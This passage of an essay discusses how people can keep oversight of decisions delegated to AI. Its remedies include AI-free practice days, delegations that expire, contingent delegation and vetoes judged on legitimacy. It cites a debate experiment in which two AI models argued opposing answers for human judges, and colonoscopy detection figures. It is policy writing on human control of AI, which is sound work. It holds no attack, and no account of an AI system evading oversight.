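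There is some good evidence for this remedy. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were the most accurate because people and AI made different kinds of error. That study combined answers instead of asking a person to choose between them. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues came closer to testing the remedy by having two AI models argue for opposing answers to questions about a story that the human judges had not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But each question had a correct answer in the text, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. When an answer depends on values, people may choose the adviser they find most agreeable, as Rabbi Chuta feared they would with religious rulings.

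### Practice without AI, and delegations that expire

Regular periods of work without AI would help people keep their skills. If the period is a fixed day each week, like the Sabbath, nobody has to prove that the break is needed. But the work done on that day may be worse. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they didn't. If a clinic with the same results worked without AI one day in five, about 3 in every 100 of its patients would have adenomas that its doctors missed but would have found with AI. A rival clinic could compete by advertising that it used AI every day.

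Nobody knows yet how much practice is enough. The Polish centres did examinations with and without AI on different days, so if the fall in detection was real, frequent unaided work didn't prevent it. Neither colonoscopy study compared doctors who had regular AI-free days with doctors who had none. Sánchez proposes auditing how well clinicians perform unaided, but says the idea still needs testing. Practice may keep people able to take over from a machine, but it won't enable them to spot the errors of one that is much better than they are.

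If a delegation expires unless someone renews it, people have to reconsider it even if they have stopped paying attention. Supporters then have to organise to keep the delegation, rather than opponents having to organise to end it. The drawbacks are repeated reviews and uncertainty for firms that have invested in the system.

Renewal can become a formality, though. Britain's armed forces need a new act of Parliament every five years to keep their system of discipline. The practice goes back to 1689, and Parliament now passes the act routinely. Firms that depend on a delegation may also try to remove the expiry date, as REWE did with Hesse's law on automated shops. The experiments on human–AI teams did not test expiry.

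In a model of what Aghion and Tirole call "contingent delegation", the boss lets the subordinate act without approval and can reverse the decision later at a cost, so she reverses it only if the harm is greater than that cost. This suggests that an expiry date on delegation to AI would work only while taking the decisions back costs less than the harm of leaving them with the AI. Suppose a city could take a benefits office back from AI at a cost of 3 in the first year. It would do so to end a harm of 5, but if trained staff have left after ten years and the cost has risen to 8, it would put up with the same harm. An expiry date doesn't reduce that cost, so the city would also have to keep some staff practised in the work.

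*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes continuously adjusting an AI system's authority as evidence about it arrives. This could restrict a failing system sooner than a fixed date would. But if the evidence concerned only performance, the system's authority would keep growing as long as it did well, as it would under a performance threshold.

### A veto that isn't judged on accuracy

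The override arithmetic counts against any veto justified by accuracy. A veto could still be justified if its holder had to judge whether a decision was legitimate, meaning whether the law permits it, whether the people affected had a hearing, and whether anybody can give them reasons they can challenge. A parole board member could then block a parole refusal that relied on evidence the prisoner never saw, even if the machine's prediction was correct.

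Checking whether a decision broke a fixed prohibition takes much less expertise than checking the AI's prediction. Someone with a 5% chance of knowing the best answer may still be able to find out whether a prisoner had a hearing, and that doesn't get harder as the AI improves. But the person needs the power to act on what they find. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that human approval is meaningful only if the approver can inspect the evidence and objections, request further checks and override the recommendation. An employer would also have to stop counting it as a mistake when the person enforces a prohibition and blocks a correct answer.

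People who can veto a decision on grounds of legitimacy will sometimes block one that would have turned out well. Krook describes the choice people would face with a wiser AI as a "catch-22", in which they either submit or assert themselves and get worse results. A veto on legitimacy also leads to some worse results, but its holder has to state the reasons for using it.

The team experiments did not test a veto of this kind, and their scoring would have counted every blocked correct answer as an error. Juries are an older example of such a veto. Since a ruling in 1670, English judges have not been able to punish jurors for their verdict, so a jury can acquit somebody who clearly broke a law it considers unjust. The same freedom allowed all-white juries in the American South to acquit white men who had murdered black people. Requiring written reasons and allowing appeals would reduce that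 danger but make the veto slower. Jurors have kept their power since 1670, but criminal courts don't compete for customers, whereas a bank whose staff could veto accurate and profitable decisions would compete with banks that had no such rule.
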